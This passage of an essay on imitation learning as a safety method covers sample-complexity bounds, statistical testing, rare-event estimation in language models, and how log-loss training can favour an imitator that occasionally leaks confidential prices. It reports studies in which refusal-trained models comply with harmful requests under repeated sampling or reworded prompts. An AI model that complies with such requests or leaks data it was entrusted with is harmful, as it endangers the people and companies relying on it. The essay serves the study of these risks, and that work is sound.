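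The difference in how many demonstrations each route would need becomes enormous at stricter targets. Foster and colleagues prove that, when the model class contains the demonstrator, log-loss training brings the squared Hellinger distance to roughly ln(number of policies in the class) divided by the number of recorded trajectories. Ignoring constant factors, a class of a million policies (ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8) needs about 1,400 recorded correspondences to bring both the squared distance and the limit on p down to 0.01.

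To keep p at 10⁻⁸ when q is 10⁻⁹, the squared distance must be below 4.7 × 10⁻⁹, which takes about 3 billion correspondences. Using total variation, the same target would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. Both numbers are larger than the number of messages in a mailbox. They also assume a class of a million policies, which is very small. Counting every setting of a network with a million 16-bit weights as a separate policy would raise the logarithm of the class size from 13.8 to 11 million.

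A better learning algorithm could do little about this. If one representative never leaks prices and another differs only in leaking them in one correspondence out of ten thousand, a hundred recordings of the second have a 99 per cent chance of containing no leak, in which case they look just like recordings of the first. Unless the model class rules out one of the two representatives in advance, a learner needs on the order of 1/p recordings to exclude a leak rate of p.

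The same arithmetic weakens premise 1. A clean record of ten thousand correspondences is compatible with a leak rate of one in five thousand. Anyone who puts a person's probability of some terrible act at one in a billion must therefore rely on something other than that person's record, such as general knowledge of what people want and can do.

### Testing the finished imitator

The company could perhaps test the imitator directly, since a program can work through far more correspondences than a person can. If the imitator's true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This chance drops below 5 per cent once np exceeds 3, so after n trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that p is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

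Three hundred trials without the event limit p to 0.01, as does a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01. Matching the 0.0008 limit from reverse KL takes about 3,800 such trials. Testing is therefore an easy way to equal or beat these limits for an event that somebody has thought of and can recognise, but only a distance bound also covers events that nobody has listed.

Testing also takes a very large number of trials at the rates that matter for a catastrophe. To bring p down to 10⁻⁹, the company needs 3 billion trials without a leak. An imitator exactly as careful as the representative would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing such a test. Measuring the rate, rather than just bounding it, takes even more trials. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10 per cent requires roughly 10¹¹ ordinary runs.

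Users of a popular system will encounter far more cases than testers can check. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million per message would happen about 2,500 times a day. A developer who had run a million trials without a failure could not rule out a rate three times as high.

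The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A million emails to simulated clients provide little evidence about how the learner will treat a real client who behaves in a way the simulated ones never do.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate small probabilities with far fewer runs, a problem that Wu and Hilton (2024) named *low probability estimation* in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They point out that a sample of n runs will almost always contain no instance of an event much rarer than 1/n, so it cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

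The experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Python code and Spanish text, and the event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. Running each model about 4.3 billion times per source established the true probabilities. The tests then used 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each estimation method was allowed only about 65,000 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find anything.

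One group of methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the event is more common, then weights each hit by the input's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered distribution makes an input a thousand times more likely, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The other group, which Wu and Hilton call *activation extrapolation*, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and estimates the small probability from its tail, so it doesn't need to find an example of the event.

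Importance sampling and extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for inputs that produce the rare output must sometimes fail. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a given output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

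A later test on the same benchmark makes the ranking look less secure. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. The main extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves step by step through activation space towards the event, gave estimates that were less biased but more scattered. It was best or tied for best when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the older extrapolation method won when underestimates were penalized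 much more heavily. The second kind of scoring is presumably better suited to a catastrophe, and it favours the method that tends to overestimate.

In these experiments the models always gave their top choice, so only the input was random. A policy that imitates a person also chooses at random among possible replies, so it can fail on rare occasions even when the message is the same. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models that had been trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer complied with the request in 1.6 per cent of cases. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model complied at least once for 74 per cent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the corresponding figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent.

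Angell and colleagues then estimated these probabilities by importance sampling, using a version of each model whose activations they had pushed towards compliance. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴.

They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.28 in the worst rewording. The lower figure is uncertain because ordinary sampling could not check a probability that small. Even so, a change this large makes an estimate for a single wording a poor guide to the risk in use, and it is an example of how premise 4 can fail.

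Yang and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. They retrained a copy of the model to make the event common, with a reverse KL penalty that discouraged the copy from concentrating on a few ways of producing it. Most of their events had the form "this token appears somewhere in the output", because they could work out the true probability of such events by another method. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in fifty-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, about 1,100 samples gave an estimate within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95 per cent of repeated attempts. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even with the retraining included, the method cut total computation more than 800-fold on average. For events that required three tokens to appear, the reduction was at most about 35-fold.

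A safety argument cannot treat an estimate of this kind as an upper bound. If the retrained copy never fails in some way that the original model does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples will not show this. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use the observed weights to certify that the copy covers every path to the event. Their models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and a token's appearance is a much simpler event than an agent's decision to delete a database.

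The weighted-ensemble method of Liu and colleagues uses the original model rather than an altered one. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how close they seem to be to the failure. It then copies some of the promising ones and discards some of the others, adjusting their weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is right on average however the groups are formed, though bad grouping makes it noisier. If no answer reaches the failure, this method also returns zero.

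In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolated from the riskiest queries in a test. For each query, they measured the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln(probability)). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests that among high scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score should fall in a straight line as that score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the score of the worst query in a much larger deployment.

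They tested this on Claude models with up to 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

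Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, which they expect to work but could not check. They also assume that real queries come from the same distribution as test queries, although they note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

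## How close log-loss training gets when the demonstrator is in the model class

All these limits on bad events start from a distance that somebody has already guaranteed. For behaviour cloning, Foster and colleagues provide the guarantee. They consider a learner with n independent recordings of whole trajectories and a finite class Π of candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's own. The learner picks the candidate with the lowest total log loss. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

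squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of candidates, and the distance is between the imitator's and demonstrator's distributions over whole trajectories. In the previous section δ stood for a distance, but here it is the chance that an unlucky set of recordings misleads the learner.

Suppose the software company has 3,700 of the representative's past correspondences and a million candidate policies, and accepts a 1 per cent chance of bad luck. Then |Π|/δ is 10⁸, whose logarithm is 18.4, and the squared distance is at most 2 × 18.4/3,700, or 0.01. (The earlier estimate of 1,400 recordings for the same distance left out the factor of 2 and the allowance for bad luck.)

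### Why the best-fitting candidate is close

The proof bounds the chance that a policy far from the representative's fits her mailbox as well as her own policy does.

Take one such rival, at a squared distance of D² from her. For each recorded correspondence, divide the rival's probability by hers. The clients' part cancels, as before. Averaged over the correspondences she produces, this ratio is 1 for almost any rival, so it cannot separate a near one from a distant one. The average of its square root can. Writing P* for her distribution and P for the rival's,

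average of √(P/P*) = Σ P* · √(P/P*) = Σ √(P · P*) = 1 − D²/2

The last step follows from expanding the square in the definition of squared Hellinger distance. For a rival at a squared distance of 0.01, the average is 0.995.

Because the recordings are independent, the product of the square roots for all 3,700 correspondences has an average of 0.995³⁷⁰⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻⁹. The rival fits the mailbox at least as well as her own policy only if this product reaches 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches 1 is at most its average, so the chance that the rival fits as well is less than one in a hundred million.

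At most a million policies in the class are this far from hers or further, so the chance that any of them fits as well as hers is below 1 per cent. When none does, her policy fits better than all of them, and since it is in the class, the learner must choose it or something close to it. This last step requires realizability. If her policy were not in the class, a distant policy would only have to fit better than the other wrong candidates to be chosen.

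The learner doesn't have to find the exact minimum. If its log loss per correspondence is above the lowest in the class by some amount, the same steps show that the bound on the squared distance grows by that amount. Because log losses add up over replies, an excess of 0.0002 per reply adds 0.01 over fifty replies and doubles the company's bound. People who train large networks can rarely tell that precisely how far they are from the lowest achievable loss.

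### Where the horizon went and how it comes back

The bound contains no H because the proof treats each whole correspondence as a single sample. Two policies that differ slightly in every reply are further apart over a long correspondence than over a short one. Longer recorded correspondences also make the difference easier to detect, and the two effects cancel.

The guarantee can still depend on the horizon if the size of the class grows with it. If the same network writes every reply, the number of candidates need not depend on the number of replies. If the company instead trained a separate model for each of the fifty replies, with a million candidates for each, the class would contain 10³⁰⁰ policies. The logarithm of the class size would rise from 13.8 to 691, and the same guarantee would require about 139,000 correspondences instead of 3,700.

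The dependence on trajectory length also returns when the quantity of interest adds up over the trajectory. For example, an imitator that writes fifty replies in a correspondence can quote a wrong price in each one, so the bound on the expected number of wrong prices is up to fifty times the bound on the probability of at least one.

The older bound, from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), grows with H² because it starts from the error rate per step. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) that no learner can avoid the H² in tabular problems, where there are S possible situations and the right choice in each situation at each step must be learned separately. In the worst case, the shortfall in total reward is at least about SH²/n, even if the learner can ask the demonstrator for help. This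 agrees with Foster's bound, where one factor of H comes from adding up rewards and the other from the size of the class. For demonstrators whose choices vary, Rajaraman and colleagues extended the older argument using the total variation distance between the learner's and demonstrator's policies at each step, but found the result loose. With A actions, that distance can shrink as slowly as √(A/n), while the average shortfall of a log-loss learner shrinks almost as fast as 1/n.

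The number of candidates is a crude measure for neural networks. For the network with a million 16-bit weights, the bound stays above 2, the largest possible squared distance, until there are about 11 million recordings. Foster and colleagues also treat infinite classes, by counting only policies that differ noticeably from one another. Alternatively, a learner can give each candidate a weight, with the weights summing to one, and penalise candidates with low weights. With a suitable penalty, the same proof gives a bound in which the logarithm of one over the demonstrator's weight replaces the logarithm of the class size. The bound can then be small even for a huge class, if the demonstrator's policy has a reasonably large weight. If a policy's weight halves with each extra bit in its description, the bound depends on the length of the demonstrator's shortest description, which nobody knows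 for a person.

### Consistent and variable demonstrators

If the representative always gives the same reply to the same history, the imitator's total variation distance from her is the probability ρ that it departs from her somewhere in the correspondence. The squared Hellinger distance is at least 2 − 2√(1 − ρ), which is at least ρ. A squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 therefore means that the imitator departs from her in at most 1 per cent of correspondences.

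For a representative whose replies vary, total variation can still be as large as 0.1. The difference arises because frequencies are hard to learn. In a hundred correspondences, a representative who gives a discount half the time will give about fifty, give or take five, so the learner can hardly distinguish her from one who gives a discount 55 per cent of the time. It can easily distinguish someone who never gives discounts from someone who gives them 5 per cent of the time, because the second has less than a 1 per cent chance of going a hundred correspondences without giving one.

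Foster and colleagues find the same split when they measure success by reward. The learner's shortfall shrinks as 1/n for a deterministic demonstrator but in general only as 1/√n for a stochastic one, and no learner can do better in the worst case. The 1/√n term in their bound is small when the demonstrator's random choices have little effect on the reward.

The faster rate that Rajaraman and colleagues prove for variable demonstrators does not contradict this, because it applies to an average over all the sets of recordings the learner might have received. In that average, an excess of discounts in one possible mailbox offsets a shortage in another. A company has one mailbox and one imitator, so it cannot rely on this cancellation. The slower rate matters less for bad events, since an event that the demonstrator almost never causes is close to the consistent case.

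### Probability for things the demonstrator never did

No mailbox contains every reply the representative might write. If the learner gives no probability to unseen replies, its log loss becomes infinite at the first new one, and if it gives them too much, it does worse on the familiar ones. Alan Turing estimated the right amount as the fraction of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. The reason is that an item removed from the sample at random is new compared with the rest exactly when it occurred once.

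Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to prove that a good predictor of text must produce falsehoods. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, that nobody could work out from other facts. Their training text contains no errors, its documents are independent, and each contains at most one such fact. In the simplest version, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true after training. With probability at least 99 per cent over n documents,

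rate of falsehoods ≥ fraction of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

*Miscalibration* is how much the model's probabilities for groups of statements differ from how often those statements occur in real text. A well-calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false, and since false ones vastly outnumber true ones, nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026) adds that a perfectly calibrated model must give some probability to statements outside its training data if even one true statement is missing from that data.

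Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". If each question has at least k plausible wrong answers, then with probability at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ fraction of questions seen once − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − miscalibration

Here n is the number of training examples, and a question counts as seen once if it appears with an actual answer exactly once. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. If a perfectly calibrated model trains on 100 million examples, and 20 per cent of them are birthdays seen once, it gets at least 18 per cent wrong. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly higher than the fraction seen once, so no bound in this setting could be much stronger.

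"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains why log-loss training should produce the kind of calibration the theorem needs. Suppose the model gives too much total probability to the answers it rates as likely. Scaling all those probabilities down by the same factor would lower the log loss, so a model that can make this adjustment has not finished training. In a test in May 2025, the language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

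These errors have zero probability under the demonstrator, because the training text contains none. A model that makes them 18 per cent of the time is therefore at a squared Hellinger distance of at least 0.18 from the demonstrator, even if it is the best-fitting candidate. This is consistent with Foster's theorem because the class has to be enormous. If each of M people could have any of 365 birthdays, the class must include 365^M tables of birthdays, and the logarithm of the class size is 5.9M. Bringing the bound down to 0.01 would take about 1,200 recordings for every person.

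An imitator may thus do things its demonstrator never does, because it cannot distinguish them from things the demonstrator has not done yet. How much this weakens the safety argument depends on the act. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors about systematic facts, such as sums, or about facts that appear many times. A threat to a client probably resembles a wrong sum more than a wrong birthday, since everything in the mailbox suggests that the representative doesn't write threats. But some harm depends on arbitrary details. An imitator that has seen the representative give out hundreds of bank account numbers may invent one for a new client and send the client's money to a stranger.

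The imitator could be trained to say that it doesn't know, but that would make it a less faithful copy of the representative, who looks the number up and states it. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard such errors as inevitable only for models trained purely to predict text. Later training can reduce the errors, but it makes the model less well calibrated.

### Actions that vary continuously

Foster's theorem suits text because tokens come from a finite list, but a steering wheel can take any angle. If a driver always turns it to exactly the same angle in the same situation, an imitator that is off by a thousandth of a degree never takes the same action. The two distributions then do not overlap, so total variation is 1 and squared Hellinger distance is 2, the largest possible values. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*,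 conclude that guarantees in these distances are unattainable for deterministic policies with continuous actions.

Some unsteadiness in the driver would help. Suppose the driver's angles follow a bell curve and the imitator's follow one of the same width, centred 0.1 degrees away. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, the squared Hellinger distance for one action is only 0.0025. With a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees, the distance is almost 2, although the imitator's steering is no worse.

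One can instead measure how far off the angle is, but then small errors may grow. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10 per cent, it is 117 times as large after fifty steps and 190 million times as large after two hundred. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially like this even in systems that look easy to control, where the effect of a push dies away quickly whether the demonstrator is steering or nobody is. Their result holds for any method that trains an imitator from recordings alone, provided the imitator's action is a smooth function of the current situation, with or without random noise of a fixed size.

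The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it has. Each demonstrator keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not match the recorded actions. An imitator that does match them destabilises one of the two systems, and its small errors then grow. The proof depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds. An imitator that writes emails does not need this knowledge, but only because the learner can make the distance between trajectory distributions small, which is not possible here.

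More elaborate policies can avoid this result. In *action chunking*, a policy commits to several actions at a time. A *diffusion policy* generates actions by gradually refining random noise, so the spread of its actions can depend on the situation. Simchowitz and colleagues tested both on a simulated system built to be hard to imitate. Ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and better still when it committed to four or eight actions at once. However, every learned policy eventually did worse than taking random actions or no action, which produced larger errors at first but did not accumulate them. If the system may be unstable, no method that uses only recordings can avoid exponential growth in error.

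Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning works if the demonstrator keeps the system stable and the recorded trajectories are sufficiently spread out. A demonstrator who strays a little and recovers may therefore teach better than one who is always exact. Adam Block and colleagues had earlier obtained guarantees for this setting with a more complicated method that uses controllers to keep the system near each demonstrated path and includes deliberately altered examples in the training data.

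The cost functions that Simchowitz and colleagues study change gradually with the trajectory, whereas whether a robot arm touches a person can depend on a millimetre's difference in its position. With a safety margin, a bound on the imitator's average deviation can also limit the probability of contact. If the demonstrator always keeps the arm at least 100 millimetres from people, and the imitator's largest deviation from the demonstrator's path averages 1 millimetre, the chance of contact is at most 1 per cent by Markov's inequality.

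## What happens when no model in the class is the demonstrator

The guarantee for log-loss training does not cover Christiano's block-stacking robot, because the robot cannot reproduce the behaviour of the person it learns from. It can copy the collapses that make up 5 per cent of the person's trials, but not the successes, which take the person three seconds and the robot ten. Training can only adjust how often the robot fails.

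| Robot's failure rate | Total variation | Squared Hellinger distance | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 1.00 | 2.00 | infinite | infinite |
| 5 per cent | 0.95 | 1.90 | infinite | infinite |
| 50 per cent | 0.95 | 1.68 | infinite | infinite |
| 100 per cent | 0.95 | 1.55 | 3.00 | infinite |

A collapse is the only outcome that the robot and the person share, so squared Hellinger distance depends here only on the collapses, and it falls as the robot has more of them. Reverse KL is infinite if the robot ever succeeds, because the person never has that outcome. If all the robot's attempts end in collapse, reverse KL is ln 20, or 3.00. Forward KL is infinite however often the robot's attempts collapse, because the person sometimes succeeds in three seconds and the robot never does. If the robot managed this once in a million attempts, forward KL would be finite,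 and it would be lowest if all the remaining attempts ended in collapse.

Suppose the person also took ten seconds once in a thousand trials. The closest robot, by squared Hellinger distance and by both directions of KL, would then match the person's ratio of one slow success to fifty collapses, and so fail 98 per cent of the time. In general, the closest imitator acts as the demonstrator does on the occasions when the demonstrator does something the imitator can also do, so if those occasions are mostly accidents, the imitator will mostly have accidents.

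The robot's owner would want it to stack the blocks slowly, which the demonstrator never does, as the essay on Arbital points out. Christiano thought it sensible to fall back on maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. But this gives up the main attraction of imitation, that nobody would need to trust a maximiser.

### The approximation factor

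The robot is an extreme case, since even its best imitation is at a squared Hellinger distance of 1.55 out of a possible 2. A network trained on the sales representative's mailbox might be able to come much closer to her, perhaps to within 0.002. The question is then whether training finds the settings that do so. Rohatgi and colleagues study guarantees of this form:

squared distance of the trained imitator ≤ C × smallest squared distance in the class + statistical error

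The statistical error shrinks to zero as recordings accumulate, but the other term stays. If C, the *approximation factor*, is 1, a learner with enough data does as well as the best candidate in the class. For very rare events, the squared distance is roughly the limit on the imitator's probability. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.002, a factor of 50 would raise the limit on the probability of a leak to 0.1, and no amount of data would lower it.

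An example adapted from one of their proofs shows how log loss can pick the wrong candidate. Suppose the representative has exactly one reply for each history and never leaks prices. One client in a thousand writes in French, and she answers all fifty of that client's messages in French. Resellers make up 23 per cent of her clients. The company's class contains two candidates:

- The *English-speaking* candidate copies her exactly, except that it gives each of her French replies a probability of only 1 per cent.
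- The *leaky* candidate copies her exactly, French included, except that it opens a fifth of its correspondences with resellers by sending them confidential prices.

The English-speaking candidate is at a squared Hellinger distance of 0.002 from the demonstrator, and the leaky one is at 0.049. Log loss ranks them in the opposite order. Each French correspondence adds 50 × ln 100, or 230, to the English-speaking candidate's loss, which averages 0.23 over all correspondences. Each reseller adds −ln 0.8, or 0.22, to the leaky candidate's loss, which averages 0.05. Log-loss training therefore favours a candidate that leaks prices in 4.6 per cent of correspondences over one that never leaks them, and more recordings make this choice more certain.

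The two measures disagree because a correspondence that a candidate gets completely wrong can add at most twice its probability to the squared Hellinger distance, but up to H ln W times its probability to the log loss. Here W is the largest ratio of the demonstrator's probability for an action to a candidate's, which is 100 in the example. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the approximation factor of log-loss training grows in proportion to H ln W in the worst case, and that no finite factor holds if W is unbounded.

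### A score that one recording cannot dominate

With no limit on computing time, a learner can bring the approximation factor down to a constant that does not depend on the horizon. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with the *ρ-estimator*, a method from statistics that compares candidates in pairs. For each recorded trajectory, let P be the probability that a candidate gives it and P′ the probability that a rival gives it. The candidate's score on that recording is

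(√P′ − √P) / (√P′ + √P)

The score lies between −1 and 1, and lower is better. The learner averages each candidate's scores against each rival over the recordings, then chooses the candidate whose worst average is lowest.

Compared with the leaky candidate, the English-speaking candidate scores almost exactly 1 on a French correspondence, no matter how badly it predicted the replies. Only one correspondence in a thousand is French, so this adds 0.001 to the average. It scores −0.056 on each correspondence with a reseller, which lowers the average by 0.013. The average is therefore about −0.012, so the English-speaking candidate wins.

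The ρ-estimator compares candidates in pairs, and a class of a million candidates has half a trillion pairs. Nobody knows an efficient way to search the settings of a large network like this. A short list needs few comparisons, though, and Rohatgi and colleagues use the method on one to fix a different weakness of log loss. If a very rare kind of client happens to turn up in the mailbox, that single correspondence can spoil the fit. To be 99 per cent sure of the result with log loss, one has to accept either an approximation factor about a hundred times larger or a statistical error that grows with the horizon. Rohatgi and colleagues instead train several imitators on separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator to choose between them on the remaining recordings.

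One remedy for very large values of W is to mix a little of the demonstrator's probability into each candidate model's during training, so that no single action can produce an enormous loss. This requires the demonstrator's own probabilities, which are available when the demonstrator is a larger language model but not when it is a person.

These repairs leave the factor of H in place. Even with unlimited data, any method that chooses the model one step at a time, without looking ahead, can have an approximation factor of order H. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that their proof is weak because the best candidate in their construction is at a squared distance of only 2⁻ᴴ. For fifty steps this is about 10⁻¹⁵, and an error fifty times as large would still be negligible. The leaky candidate is better evidence that the problem could matter in practice, but it only concerns log loss.

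### A rare context that spoils the fit

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler example in which log loss goes wrong. The demonstrator writes sequences of H tokens, each 0 or 1, in one of two contexts. In the common context, each token is a fair coin toss. In the rare context, which has probability 1/H, every token is 1.

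The model has a single parameter θ, between 0 and 1, which it uses in both contexts. Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns a score into a probability. The model writes a 1 with probability σ(θ) in the rare context and σ(θ/√H) in the common context. When θ is 0, both probabilities are one half, so the model is exactly right in the common context but very inaccurate in the rare one. When θ is 1, it writes a 1 about 73 per cent of the time in the rare context, but its probability of writing a 1 in the common context rises slightly above one half.

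For sequences of 10,000 tokens, the two settings compare as follows:

| Measure | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0002 | 0.062 |
| Forward KL | 0.69 | 0.44 |

Log loss is lowest at θ = 1. Moving there from θ = 0 raises the probability of the correct sequence in the rare context from about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ to 10⁻¹³⁶¹. The model will never write that sequence in either case, but the change lowers the log loss in that context by 3,800. Because the context has a probability of one in 10,000, this lowers the average loss by 0.38, which outweighs the increase of 0.125 from the common context.

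The trained model is a coin that comes up 1 with probability 0.5025, compared with 0.5 for the demonstrator. Over 10,000 tosses, this adds 25 to the expected number of ones, which is half a standard deviation. The demonstrator produces more than 5,200 ones with probability of about 3 in 100,000, and the trained model does so about seven times as often. The trained model's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is about 300 times that of the best model in the class, and this ratio grows in proportion to H.

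The whole error comes from using one parameter for both contexts when no value of it fits both. It remains even though the learner has infinite data and finds the exact minimum of the log loss. Drift adds no error either, because each token depends only on the context, so an early mistake cannot lead to later ones.

### How much of the amplification efficient training can avoid

The ρ-estimator has a constant approximation factor but is impractical, while log-loss training is practical but has a factor of order H. Jiang and colleagues find that a learner that runs in polynomial time and is *proper*, meaning that it returns a model from the class, can achieve a factor of order √H. For a sequence of 10,000 tokens, this factor is 100, compared with 10,000 for log-loss training, ignoring constants.

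Their algorithm limits the influence of exceptional recordings. In ordinary training, each recording pulls the parameters towards values that would make it more likely, and the pull of a badly fitted recording can be of order H. The algorithm gives each recording a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the weighted pulls are not too large in any direction. Under its rules, the penalty is small for reducing the weights of a few exceptional recordings and large for reducing those of many typical ones. The exceptional recordings still have some influence, which the algorithm counteracts by adding back a small multiple, τ, of the ordinary unweighted pull. If α is the share of exceptional recordings, the resulting errors are of order α/τ and τHα. They balance when τ is 1/√H, and each is then of order √H · α.

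The factor of √H therefore multiplies only α, which measures how much of the demonstrator's behaviour the best candidate badly underestimates. If some candidate gives every trajectory at least half the demonstrator's probability, α is zero and the factor is a constant. The factor is also never larger than about the number of parameters, so the algorithm avoids the amplification completely in the coin example, which has only one parameter.

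Jiang and colleagues prove that no efficient proper learner can do better. They build imitation problems out of Label Cover, the task of labelling the points of a network so that each connected pair of labels obeys a given rule. It is NP-hard even to tell networks where every rule can hold at once from those where only a small fraction can. In their construction, a model's parameters encode a labelling, so an efficient proper learner whose factor was a small enough multiple of √H could tell the two kinds of network apart. The result assumes that no fast randomised algorithm can solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe.

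The theorems cover a narrow class of models. Tokens are binary, each token's score is a linear function of fixed features, and the scores are bounded so tightly that every token has a probability of at least 12 per cent. No such model could imitate a person who almost never does something that takes only a single token. The bound for efficient learners also assumes that the learner is proper, meaning that it must output a model from the class. A generator from outside the class could handle all the hard cases in the proof by reading one sign in the context, and Jiang and colleagues leave open how well such improper learners can do in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove bounds for improper learners, but these rule out only factors that grow more slowly than any power of the horizon or the number of parameters. A developer who can train a larger or differently built network may therefore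 avoid the √H, but nobody has proved this.

### Whether the amplification comes from the measure

Xu and colleagues measure both the imitator and the best candidate by forward KL between distributions over whole trajectories. The approximation factor then hardly exceeds 1, as expected, since log loss minimises forward KL. They prove that with finite data the factor can be arbitrarily close to 1, but with a larger statistical error. They call the factor's growth with H under squared Hellinger distance "a metric-induced artifact".

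The horizon reappears in their statistical error, which is roughly

H · G · ln(number of policies/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recordings, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and G is an upper limit on ln W. Suppose the network uses the same settings for every reply, there are a million candidates, and each gives every action at least a millionth of the representative's probability for it, so that G is 13.8. Leaving out constants, reducing this error to 0.01 would take about 1.3 million recorded correspondences of fifty replies. Under the theorem for a class that contains the demonstrator, 3,700 were enough to reach the same figure in squared Hellinger distance. Xu and colleagues prove that some growth with H is unavoidable in forward KL, but they would rather have the horizon appear in the statistical error than in the approximation factor, because more data can reduce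 only the statistical error.

However, the imitator is the same whichever measure one uses. In the coin example, log-loss training picks θ = 1, with a forward KL of 0.44. Since this is the lowest in the class, the approximation factor is exactly 1. But with a forward KL of 0.44, Pinsker's inequality only guarantees that total variation is at most 0.47, while θ = 0 would have had a total variation of 0.0001. Jiang and colleagues point out that the best forward KL in this class stays above 0.31 however long the sequences are, even as the best squared Hellinger distance shrinks towards zero. The amplification disappears from the ratio under forward KL because every model in the class has a high forward KL, including the one that is almost perfect. The amplification still seems real for someone who wants to limit the probability of a bad event.

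The forward KL result is still useful if the class contains a candidate with small forward KL. Log-loss training will then find one nearly as good, with no penalty for long trajectories beyond the extra data. Foster and colleagues had earlier proved something similar for a version of the chi-squared divergence that divides by the candidate's probability. In practice, the usefulness of these results depends on the kind of misspecification a company faces. A candidate that is slightly wrong everywhere may be close by all these measures, but one that is exactly right except for a few clients it cannot handle at all will be close in squared Hellinger distance and far in forward KL.

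The limit G also allows a model to do things the demonstrator never does. It requires the demonstrator's probability for any action to be at most e^G times the model's, which excludes a model that leaves out something the demonstrator occasionally does, but it doesn't limit the reverse ratio. The leaky candidate easily satisfies it, with a G of 0.22, although it sends out confidential prices and the representative never does.

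A developer would normally satisfy the assumption by giving every action a minimum probability. If the minimum is one in a million and a single action can leak the prices, an imitator that writes fifty replies will leak them in at least one correspondence in 20,000, even if the representative does so once in a billion. The minimum itself need not be a serious problem, because reducing it to 10⁻¹² lowers this bound to 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and only doubles G. But the assumption does not keep the imitator's probability of a leak near the minimum.

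### Whether a person could be in the class

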